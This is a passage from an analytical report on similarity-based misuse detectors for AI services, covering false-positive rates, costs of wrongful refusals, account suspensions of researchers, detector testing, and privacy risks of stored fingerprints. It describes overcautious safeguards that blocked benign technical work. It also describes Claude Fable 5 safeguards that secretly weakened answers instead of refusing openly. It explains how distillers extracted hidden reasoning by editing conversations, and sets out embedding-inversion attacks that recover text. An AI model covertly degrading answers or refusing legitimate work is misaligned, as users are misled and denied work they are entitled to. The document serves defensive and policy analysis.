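| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99% |

Catching every abusive request in the first example would raise the share of correct flags only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one legitimate request in 11,000.

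The operator can also apply the detector where abuse is more common. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes this approach with a different safeguard. Claude's reasoning reaches developers in encrypted blocks, and distillers had found that they could get Claude to print it by editing the conversation before a block. Anthropic stopped accepting such edits, first from new accounts, where it saw the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. The rule covers every account on two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

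If abuse were ten times as common among new accounts as in the first example, 47% of the same detector's flags would be correct instead of 8%. But most of the mistaken flags would fall on honest new customers, who have no history with the operator that could help clear them.

### Repeated tests on the same account

The more requests a legitimate account sends, the more likely it is to be falsely flagged at least once, just as a false match becomes more likely as the log grows. If errors are independent and the false-flag rate per request, *e*, is 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag in a month is 9.5% for an account that sends 100 requests and 63% for one that sends 1,000. An operator that banned accounts on their first flag would soon lose most of its large customers.

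If the operator waits for five flags in a month before acting, an account with 1,000 requests has only a 0.4% chance of reaching that threshold by accident, but an account with 10,000 requests still has a 97% chance. The operator should therefore judge an account by the share of its requests that are flagged. This share is unreliable for small accounts because one or two flags can change it a lot.

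The same problem arises when the detector classifies whole accounts. Suppose an operator has a million accounts, of which 100 are abusive, and a daily test flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. The test would wrongly flag about 1,000 accounts on the first day. If each day's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 29,600 legitimate accounts (3%) at least once in 30 days. Even if it caught all 100 abusive accounts in that time, only 0.3% of the flagged accounts would be abusive.

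The errors are unlikely to be independent. A customer's template stays the same from day to day, so a detector that mistakes it for a campaign one day will probably do so the next. The monthly total would then be well below 29,600, but the same few customers would be flagged every day. An average false-positive rate of 0.1% could mean that every customer loses one request in 1,000, or that one customer in 1,000 loses all of them.

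Safeguards that affect a very small share of all traffic can affect a large share of one customer's requests. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a description of safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that limit help with developing competing models. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and accounted for all of the effect, the safeguards would affect at least 30% of their requests. This isn't a false-positive rate, because the estimate includes requests that Anthropic intended to restrict.

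### What Anthropic's reported rate covers

The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that its safety system against distillation has "a false positive rate of less than 0.1%". The Tribune attributes the rate to the two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Neither gives the unit, and three readings are possible:

- The detector flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests. This is the usual technical meaning, and it allows up to 10,000 wrong refusals in 10 million legitimate requests.
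- It flags fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate accounts, each of which might lose many requests.
- Fewer than one in 1,000 of the requests it refuses are legitimate. This would be a much stronger claim, because it depends on how common abuse is as well as on how the classifier treats legitimate requests.

Under either reading, the rate is for a classifier trained to recognise what a user is requesting. A detector that counts similar prompts makes different mistakes, so an operator can't assume that its rate would also be below 0.1%.

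A false-positive rate can lose its unit when one source quotes another. *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post by the identity-verification company Didit, cites a detector with a 0.3% false-positive rate on benign queries. The figure appears to come from Liu, Guo and Dong, who obtained it for windows of 1,500 queries. For half a million benign queries, which fill about 333 windows, a 0.3% rate would produce about one false alarm if it applied per window and 1,500 if it applied per query.

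### What a wrong refusal costs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards were "deliberately conservative" and sometimes blocked benign technical work, according to Bricken and colleagues. A refusal cost the customer little money, because Anthropic did not charge for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. Such requests also did not count against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much an account can send in a given time, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

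Anthropic now bills customers for requests it refuses before producing any output in three categories: biological harm, help with developing competing AI models, and extraction of Claude's reasoning. According to KultureGeek, the billing began on 24 September. Anthropic says it aims to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and it chose the categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives". It doesn't bill for these refusals in other categories, including cybersecurity. All refused requests now count against rate limits, so a wrong refusal can also delay the customer's other work.

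Wrong refusals would add at most 0.1%, on average, to what legitimate customers pay for input, if Anthropic's rate counts requests and refused requests are about as long as others. The added cost to a single customer could be much higher. Anthropic warns in its guide that a prompt may trigger the reasoning-extraction classifier if it asks the model to fill in a scratchpad before answering, or to put its reasoning in a particular field. The instruction may be in a system prompt or a tool description. A developer who added such a field to a template could therefore be billed for a refusal on every request that uses the template.

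Sending the request to another model doesn't solve this case, because Anthropic recommends no fallback for that category and tells developers to change the prompt. In the billed categories where a fallback is available, the customer pays for both the refusal and the second attempt. For an agent that resends 100,000 tokens of context at every step, a single wrong refusal means paying for those input tokens without getting an answer.

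One refusal can also affect the rest of a conversation. Bricken and colleagues warn that resending the conversation to the same model triggers the block again, because the refused text is still in the history. If the customer has set up a fallback model, Anthropic's system can send later turns straight to it for about an hour. This avoids repeated refusals, but the customer gets a different model from the one they chose.

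In June 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, complained that after one false block, even "hi" triggered another in the same session. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an independent guide by yurukusa, collects these reports but includes no confirmation from Anthropic. The reports concern a policy filter, but a similarity detector could fail in the same way if it fingerprinted the whole conversation with each new message.

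Developers also spend time working around mistaken blocks. For an older model, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises them to rephrase requests to avoid biology where possible, retry with another model, and keep a record of blocked requests to look for patterns. A large company can assign an engineer to this, but a student or a small charity may give up.

The rule against editing earlier parts of a conversation applies regardless of intent, so no customer is falsely accused or has to prove that they are honest. But it places a modest, predictable burden on many customers whose legitimate programs shorten old messages, insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning blocks removed instead of receiving an error. The request then succeeds, although Anthropic warns that the model may produce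 significantly more output tokens.

Wrongly flagged users are worse off when the restriction is hidden. Instead of refusing, the Fable 5 safeguards that Willison described made the model less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt. A legitimate researcher would have seen a poor answer and had no reason to complain to Anthropic about a safeguard. A day later, Willison (2026) published Anthropic's apology. The company had chosen hidden safeguards because it could aim them more narrowly and expected very few false positives, but it now called that "the wrong tradeoff". It replaced them with a visible switch to another model and a stated reason for each refusal.

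### Suspended researchers and the case for a safe harbour

A suspension takes away every use of the account, including work that had nothing to do with the flag. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that researchers acting in good faith have had their accounts suspended without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They cite an article by Marcus and Southen, and Southen is one of their co-authors, so this is partly a complaint from the people affected. The paper shows that such suspensions happen, but not how often or whether similarity detectors caused them, though a researcher who varies one prompt hundreds of times would be easy for such a detector to flag.

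The harm extends to researchers who keep their accounts. Longpre and colleagues conclude that fear of suspension leads some people to delay safety work or choose milder topics, while others share their findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal discussions among themselves and with peers, not on a survey, but the incentive is plausible because researchers often use the same account for other projects. Outsiders also have few alternatives, because they need an account to use the leading models, and the models' answers are not public, as many social media posts are.

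Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from moderation and suspension. They cite a precedent in computer security, where the US Department of Justice issued guidance in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith research.

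A distiller could claim to be a researcher, but if the AI company decided whom to believe, it could favour researchers who rarely criticise it. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that companies let trusted universities or non-profit organisations authorise accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

Outside authorisation suits a similarity detector well. A university could confirm who the researcher is, and the researcher could agree on a number of prompts in advance. An audit of 10,000 prompts is far smaller than the Alibaba campaign, so an operator could allow many such audits without helping a distiller much. Independent researchers without a university would still need the second route.

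### Testing before the detector can act

The operator should first run the detector on hard negatives, which are legitimate cases that closely resemble abuse. The best ones come from real customers who have agreed to let their prompts be used. They might include a shop's catalogue job, a benchmark run, a fairness audit and a security course that quotes old jailbreaks. Unrelated benign prompts, like those in the BinaryShield test, are too easy a test to replace them.

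A test with no false positives doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *e*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

With 3,000 cases and no false positives, the operator can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. One false positive raises the bound to about 0.16%, and two raise it to 0.21%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases with no false positives.

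The test cases have to be independent, which is difficult to arrange with templated prompts. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 customers, and the detector treats all of a customer's prompts alike, the test contains only 30 independent cases. Finding no false positives would then show only that the false positive rate is below 9.5%, with 95% confidence.

Weaker dependence also reduces the effective sample size. If each customer supplies *m* prompts, and the results for two prompts from the same customer have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly the number of prompts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 100 prompts per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 3,000 prompts count as about 275 and the bound rises to 1.1%. Sampling one prompt from each of 3,000 customers is therefore better than sampling 100 from each of 30. To make a claim about accounts, an operator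 should test 3,000 separate accounts, each with its normal traffic.

The second stage is a silent run, in which the detector records what it would have flagged but takes no action. Live traffic contains uses that nobody thought to put in the test set. The run should last at least a month, because some jobs run only at month-end.

Reviewers can then check a random sample of the flags. If they read 400 and find 33 correct, the estimated share of correct flags is 8.25%, plus or minus about 2.7 percentage points. They should also read some unflagged prompts, especially from known campaigns, or the operator won't learn what the detector misses.

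Anthropic's earlier work on constitutional classifiers, which look for jailbreaks, shows the value of measuring on live traffic. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports that the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on production traffic, while in other tests the system had "impractically high refusal rates". For an operator with 10 million requests a day, that increase would mean 38,000 more refusals daily. This figure includes correct refusals, so the operator would still need reviewers to find out how many were wrong.

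Abuse continues during a silent run because the detector takes no action. To limit this, the operator could keep its existing safeguards running and let reviewers act on clear cases.

### Choosing a response

Similarity is most useful for deciding which cases a person should look at. Reviewing the 10,899 daily flags in the earlier example separately, at two minutes each, would take 363 hours, a full day's work for about 45 people. If the flags fell into groups of about 100 similar prompts, reviewing the 109 groups at ten minutes each would take 18 hours.

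The response should also depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. Let *p* be the probability that it is, *B* the harm that a response prevents when the flag is correct, and *C* the harm it does to a legitimate user when the flag is wrong. Acting does more good than harm on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means that

*B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

When only 8.3% of flags are correct, each correct flag has to prevent at least 11 times the harm that a false flag does to a legitimate user. A short delay might meet that test, but a ban rarely would. When 90% of flags are correct, each correct flag has to prevent only one-ninth of the harm that a false flag does.

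The table gives one possible scale of responses.

| Response | What a legitimate user loses | Evidence the operator might require |
|---|---|---|
| Record the match and watch for more | Nothing immediate | An unusual number of matches |
| Slow down or cap the matching requests | Time | A fast-growing group of similar prompts |
| Use another model or withhold the reasoning | Some quality | A match with a known harvesting template |
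| Ask the account holder to verify their identity | Effort and some privacy | Similar prompts together with suspicious account data |
| Suspend the account, with notice | All access | A reviewer's decision based on several kinds of evidence |

The order of responses could change with the threat. An operator might block quickly on weak evidence when someone seems close to getting dangerous instructions out of a model. With suspected harvesting, it can usually slow the requests for a few hours while someone reviews them. A cap should also apply only to the matching requests, so that a company whose reporting tool is flagged can still use its customer-service chatbot.

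### Registered templates and appeals

Customers who know their work will look repetitive could register it in advance. A shop, for example, would submit its product template and expected volume, and the operator would store the template's fingerprint with the shop's account. Matching prompts from that account would then raise an alarm only if their volume or the text filling the template's slots differed from what the shop had described.

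Registration should exempt a template only for the account that registered it. Otherwise, a harvester could copy the template and send prompts from other accounts without being flagged. Registrations should also expire, perhaps after a year, and the operator should still check registered prompts for harmful content. Registration doesn't help customers who have never heard of it, so the operator still needs to choose the threshold carefully.

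In the remaining cases, customers can appeal only if they know they have been flagged. The notice should give the time, the requests affected and a general reason, such as "many similar prompts from linked accounts". The operator can leave out the threshold and the matching prompts, since those would help an attacker and might expose other customers. Anthropic's guide for developers describes a basic version of this for refusals. The response names the policy area behind the refusal, and a developer whose reworded request still fails can contact support with the request ID.

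Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal, within a stated time. A business that depends on the service may not survive a suspension of several weeks, even if it wins the appeal. The operator could restore limited access in the meantime when the evidence is mainly similar wording. If the appeal succeeds, the operator should refund any charges for blocked requests, remove the flag from linked accounts and add the case to its hard negatives.

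Successful appeals undercount false positives because many wrongly suspended users will not appeal. If a detector wrongly suspends 1,000 accounts and only one owner in ten appeals, the operator learns of at most 100 mistakes. To estimate the rest, reviewers would have to re-examine a random sample of uncontested suspensions without knowing the first decision.

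## What stored fingerprints reveal about users

To investigate campaigns and judge appeals, an operator has to keep fingerprints for some time, usually with an account number attached. This log isn't anonymous, even though nobody can read a prompt by looking at its fingerprint. Fingerprints show which prompts are alike, and anyone with access to the log can use this to learn what a user wrote.

### Testing a guess

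Suppose a dishonest employee of the operator wants to know who has asked how to report a manager for fraud. The employee computes the fingerprint of that question and searches the log for close matches. A cryptographic hash allows the same test, but only if the guess has exactly the right wording. A locality-sensitive hash also shows how close a wrong guess is. With 768 random hyperplanes, the fingerprints of the guess and the real prompt differ in about 194 bits if their cosine similarity is 0.7, and in about 110 if it is 0.9. The employee can improve the guess by keeping each change that reduces the number of differing bits.

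Someone who steals the log needs the same hash function to do this. An operator that uses random hyperplanes can keep the random vectors secret, much as Blacklight keeps its salt secret. BinaryShield uses the signs of the numbers in the embedding, so anyone who can run the same embedding model can compute its codes, apart from the noise.

MinHash fingerprints can reveal a prompt's wording if the operator stores full 64-bit values and uses no secret. Each stored value is the hash of one shingle, and a different shingle is very unlikely to produce the same value, so an attacker can hash candidate shingles and look for matches. Ten thousand common words form a trillion three-word sequences. At a billion hashes a second, hashing them all takes about 17 minutes for one hash function, or 28 hours for 100. With 100 hash functions, each of prompt A's 18 shingles has a 99.7% chance of appearing in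 the fingerprint at least once, so the attacker could recover nearly all of them and use their overlaps to reconstruct the sentence.

Keeping only the last 8 bits of each value prevents this lookup, because about four billion of the trillion sequences would match each shortened value. The attacker could still test a guess at the whole prompt. Adding a secret to every shingle before hashing prevents outsiders from using the lookup or testing guesses, but an employee who can use the secret could still do both.

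### Linking a person's prompts

Anyone holding the log can estimate how similar the embeddings of any two prompts were, without guessing any text or having the random vectors. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (2023) notes that the share of bits that differ between two codes gives this estimate.

Stored fingerprints can connect accounts that a person meant to keep separate. If somebody asks about the same rare illness from a work account and a private one, close matches over several months suggest that one person owns both. Operators use the same kind of evidence to find coordinated campaigns. An attacker who learns what one prompt is about can also more easily guess the others in a group with similar fingerprints.

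*Sub-Linear Privacy-Preserving Near-Neighbor Search* (2016) proposes a way to hide loose similarities. It combines *k* SimHash bits into one new bit with a second hash function, so that two new bits agree with probability

((1 − θ/π)^*k* + 1)/2.

With *k* = 8 and 768 new bits, two prompts with a cosine of 0.3 differ in about 378 bits on average, barely fewer than the 382.5 for a cosine of 0. In the ordinary code they differ in 310 bits, far enough below the 384 for a cosine of 0 to show clearly that they are related. Two prompts with a cosine of 0.9 differ in about 273 new bits, so near-copies still stand out. The method therefore hides that two prompts share a broad topic, but it does little to stop someone from confirming a good guess at a prompt or linking one person's repeated questions.

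### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker who has a full embedding may not need to guess. Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text:

1. A language model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, writes a first guess from the embedding.
2. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess.
3. A second model compares the two embeddings and rewrites the guess to bring them closer.
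4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the guess stops improving.

Morris and colleagues' method for reconstructing text from embeddings recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. They concluded that embeddings need the same precautions as raw data.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the main test with the released models in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* and recovered 94% of the texts exactly. The share fell to 8% on longer passages of about 81 tokens, with a different embedding model. They also tried leaked passwords, which carry little meaning for an embedding to capture, and recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones.

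The test data most similar to an operator's log were instructions of 60 to 80 characters. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces. The health questions may have been easier to recover because many follow set patterns, such as "What are the symptoms of...". People type questions like these into chatbots and want to keep them private, though the test did not include medical records.

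*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a newer attack that doesn't need a separately trained model for each embedding model, and reports that it recovered sensitive information from over 80% of a set of company emails. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports that all the attacks it surveys require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings. Using a private embedding model therefore makes an outsider's attack harder, but many operators will use a public one.

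Rounding embeddings or adding noise to them gives some protection. When Seputis and colleagues rounded each number to 8 bits, the recovered text's BLEU score fell from 59 to 19 on one collection, while search quality stayed the same. BLEU measures how much the word sequences overlap with the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100. But they used inversion models trained on unrounded embeddings, and an attacker who trained on rounded ones might do better.

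In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added random noise to every number in the embedding, at a level that earlier work had recommended as a defence. They then trained a network, using only noisy embeddings, to remove some of the noise. On a set of toxic prompts, text recovered from the noisy embeddings had a BLEU score of 21 without this network and 72 with it, compared with 81 when there was no noise. The attacker has to know roughly how strong the noise is, but can estimate it to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times and measuring how much the embedding varies. Stronger noise would protect the text better, but search works well only if the noise is small (*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, 2026).

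### Recovering text from binary codes

These attacks started from embeddings with at least 8 bits per number, while BinaryShield keeps only one bit per number. Gill and colleagues argue that discarding the magnitudes makes reconstruction exponentially harder, because many embeddings share the same code. But few of those embeddings come from a prompt that someone would plausibly write. If a language model can narrow each next word to about 1,000 equally likely choices, a 20-word prompt like A contains about 200 bits of information. A 768-bit code can hold that much, although the embedding may have lost some of the wording before the operator took the signs.

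An attacker might first estimate the full embedding from the code and then apply a method like vec2text. *Learning Compressed Sentence Representations for On-Device Text Processing* (2019) shows that part of the first step can be simple, since it maps binary sentence codes back to approximate embeddings with a single linear transformation. That system trained its codes to allow this reconstruction, so sign bits produced without such training might give a worse estimate.

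Attacks on other kinds of data have recovered information directly from binary hashes. In *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023) studied Google's plan, since abandoned, for an advertising system that would reduce each person's browsing history to a short SimHash code. They trained a network to generate plausible histories, then searched each one for a subset whose code matched the target. Using film-viewing records in place of browsing data, they reconstructed at least 10% of the history for 30% of users. They found a match for every 5-bit code they tried but for only 11% of 25-bit codes. Longer codes are harder to match exactly, but they contain more information about the original.

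Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, rebuilt approximate faces, with recognisable features such as hair colour and face shape, from four image hashes, three of them binary. They trained their network on only 1,000 photographs, using a graphics processor from 2015. They concluded that people should treat such hashes almost as carefully as the images. Faces are much more regular than prompts, so this doesn't show how much text an attacker could recover, but it is a good reason not to assume that a binary code is irreversible.

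### BinaryShield's protections

BinaryShield applies its protections before a fingerprint leaves the service that detected the attack. First, software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with placeholders, so "Transfer $5000 from John Smith's account 123456789" becomes "Transfer [AMOUNT] from [PERSON]'s account [ACCOUNT]". The software can miss details, as Gill and colleagues acknowledge, and an unusual story may identify someone even without a name. The service then computes an embedding of the remaining text and keeps only the sign of each number in it.

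The last step is randomised response, a method from the 1960s for asking survey questions that people may not want to answer truthfully. Each person adds a known amount of chance to the answer, so no single answer proves anything, but a researcher can still estimate the overall result. BinaryShield does this to every bit, keeping it with probability

*p* = e^α/(e^α + 1)

and flipping it otherwise. A smaller α means more noise. At α = 2, the setting in the main tests, each bit flips with probability 0.12, which changes about 92 of the 768 bits.

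The service sends the noisy code to the company's other services, which have fingerprinted their own prompts the same way. Each searches its log for codes within a chosen distance and reports only the number of matches. In Gill and colleagues' example, one service finds two similar prompts and another finds one. Each then follows its own policy without sharing the matching prompts.

Match counts can also leak information. An employee who can send fingerprints to other services could guess a prompt, submit its fingerprint, and learn from a count of one that somebody had written something similar. Services could refuse to report counts below five, but an attack that had reached another service only once or twice would then go unnoticed. Restricting who can send fingerprints and recording every search would interfere less with detection.

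### How noise affects matching

When both services add noise, a pair of bits that originally agreed will differ if exactly one of them flips. With a flip probability of *q*, this happens with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), or 0.21 at α = 2. A pair that originally differed still differs with probability 0.79. The expected distance therefore changes from *D* to

(1 − 2*q*)²*D* + 768 × 2*q*(1 − *q*), or about 0.58*D* + 161.

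The expected distance rises from 110 to 225 bits at a cosine of 0.9, and from 310 to 341 at a cosine of 0.3. The gap shrinks from 200 bits to 116, and a cut-off halfway between the two new distances is only about four standard deviations from each. About one pair in 80,000 with a cosine of 0.3 would then fall within the cut-off by chance. If every prompt in a log of 100 million had a cosine of 0.3 with the new one, the search would return more than 1,000 false matches.

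A service could leave the noise out of its own log and add it only to the fingerprints it sends. The two distances would then be about 175 and 328, which are easier to tell apart. But anyone who stole the log would get the fingerprints without noise.

The table shows Gill and colleagues' F1 scores for matching paraphrases. Its third column shows the most information that 768 noisy bits can carry about the original code, calculated with a standard formula from information theory.

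| α | Chance that a bit flips | Most information (bits) | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 9 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 242 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 12% | 363 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 5% | 557 | 0.95 |

At α = 0.25, the fingerprint reveals very little, but the detector scores slightly worse than one that matches every pair. At α = 1.5 and above, the detector works well on labelled pairs, but the fingerprint can again hold more than the estimated 200 bits of information in a short prompt.

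Noise reduces accuracy more in a search. In a log of 50,000 entries, the right match ranked first for 86.0% of attacks with full embeddings, 72.6% at α = 1.5, and 44.1% at α = 1.

### How strong the privacy guarantee is

Randomised response provides differential privacy, a formal limit on how much more likely any output can be with one input than with another. For a single bit, the limit is a factor of e^α, or about 7.4 at α = 2. This gives users deniability, because a 1 in the noisy code could easily have been a 0 in the original.

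But the privacy budget α applies to each bit, and a fingerprint has 768 bits. If α is 2 and two prompts have opposite signs at every bit, the factors multiply to e^(768 × 2), a worst-case total budget of 1,536. One prompt could then be about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as likely as the other to produce a given code, so the guarantee is very weak. To bring the total down to 2, the operator would have to set α to about 0.0026, which would make the bits almost pure noise.

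Someone with a long list of likely prompts could test each one against a noisy fingerprint and pick out the right one with little doubt, although a worst-case limit alone doesn't prove that an attack will succeed. The correct prompt's code, computed without noise, would differ from the noisy fingerprint in about 92 bits, with a standard deviation of 9. The code of an unrelated prompt with a cosine of 0 would differ in about 384 bits. A close paraphrase whose code is 110 bits from the correct prompt's noiseless code would be about 175 bits from the noisy fingerprint.

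Sending the same prompt's fingerprint several times with fresh noise weakens the protection further, because an attacker can take the most common value at each bit position. The expected number of wrong bits falls from 92 with one copy to 30 with three, 11 with five, and fewer than two with nine. A popular attack could easily trigger that many alerts. The service can prevent this by storing the first noisy version and resending it, but near-copies of the prompt would still get fresh noise and help the attacker.

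Gill and colleagues did not test whether anyone could reconstruct prompts from the fingerprints, and describe that as a separate question. Their threat model covers an attacker who sends malicious prompts but has no access to logs or fingerprints. It leaves out dishonest employees and stolen databases, which are the main risks to users' privacy. The claim that the fingerprints are safe to share therefore lacks the most relevant test.

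Fingerprints are still much safer to exchange than raw text. A colleague who receives a prompt can read it right away, including any personal details that the software missed, but recovering a prompt from its fingerprint takes a good guess or a technical attack. Many of the shared prompts will also be jailbreaks that are already public. People whose private prompts a filter has mistaken for attacks have the most to lose. The benefit may well justify this risk when fingerprints are shared within one company and access is tightly controlled. Publishing them or giving them to other companies would require much stronger evidence.

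### Retention and deletion

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the operator agrees not to store their prompts. If such a contract mentions only prompts and answers, the two sides may disagree about whether it also covers fingerprints of the prompts, such as embeddings and hashes. The contract should name these and state how long the operator keeps them. A customer who wants no record at all could ask the operator to compare each prompt with a list of known attacks in memory and then discard the fingerprint, but the operator could then no longer find campaigns in that customer's traffic.

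Gill and colleagues list the EU's GDPR and the US health-privacy law HIPAA among the rules that restrict how services handle prompts. They present fingerprints as a way to share information while complying, but offer no legal analysis to support this. A fingerprint stored beside an account number is information about a particular customer, and removing the number may not be enough if the remaining codes can still link that person's prompts. It is safer to treat fingerprints as personal data unless a lawyer has advised otherwise for the countries concerned.

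When a user deletes a conversation, the operator also has to delete every copy of its fingerprints, including those in backups and those sent to other services. This requires a record of which fingerprints came from which conversation. A shorter retention period makes deletion easier. The operator could keep fingerprints of confirmed attacks for a year and let those of ordinary prompts expire after a week or a month, depending on how slowly the campaigns it wants to detect develop.

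With random hyperplanes, the operator can also change the secret vectors every month and destroy the old ones. Nobody could then compare a code from March with one from June, or test new guesses against the March log. The operator would lose track of campaigns that span a change, but could limit this by computing codes with both the old and new vectors during the last few days of each month.
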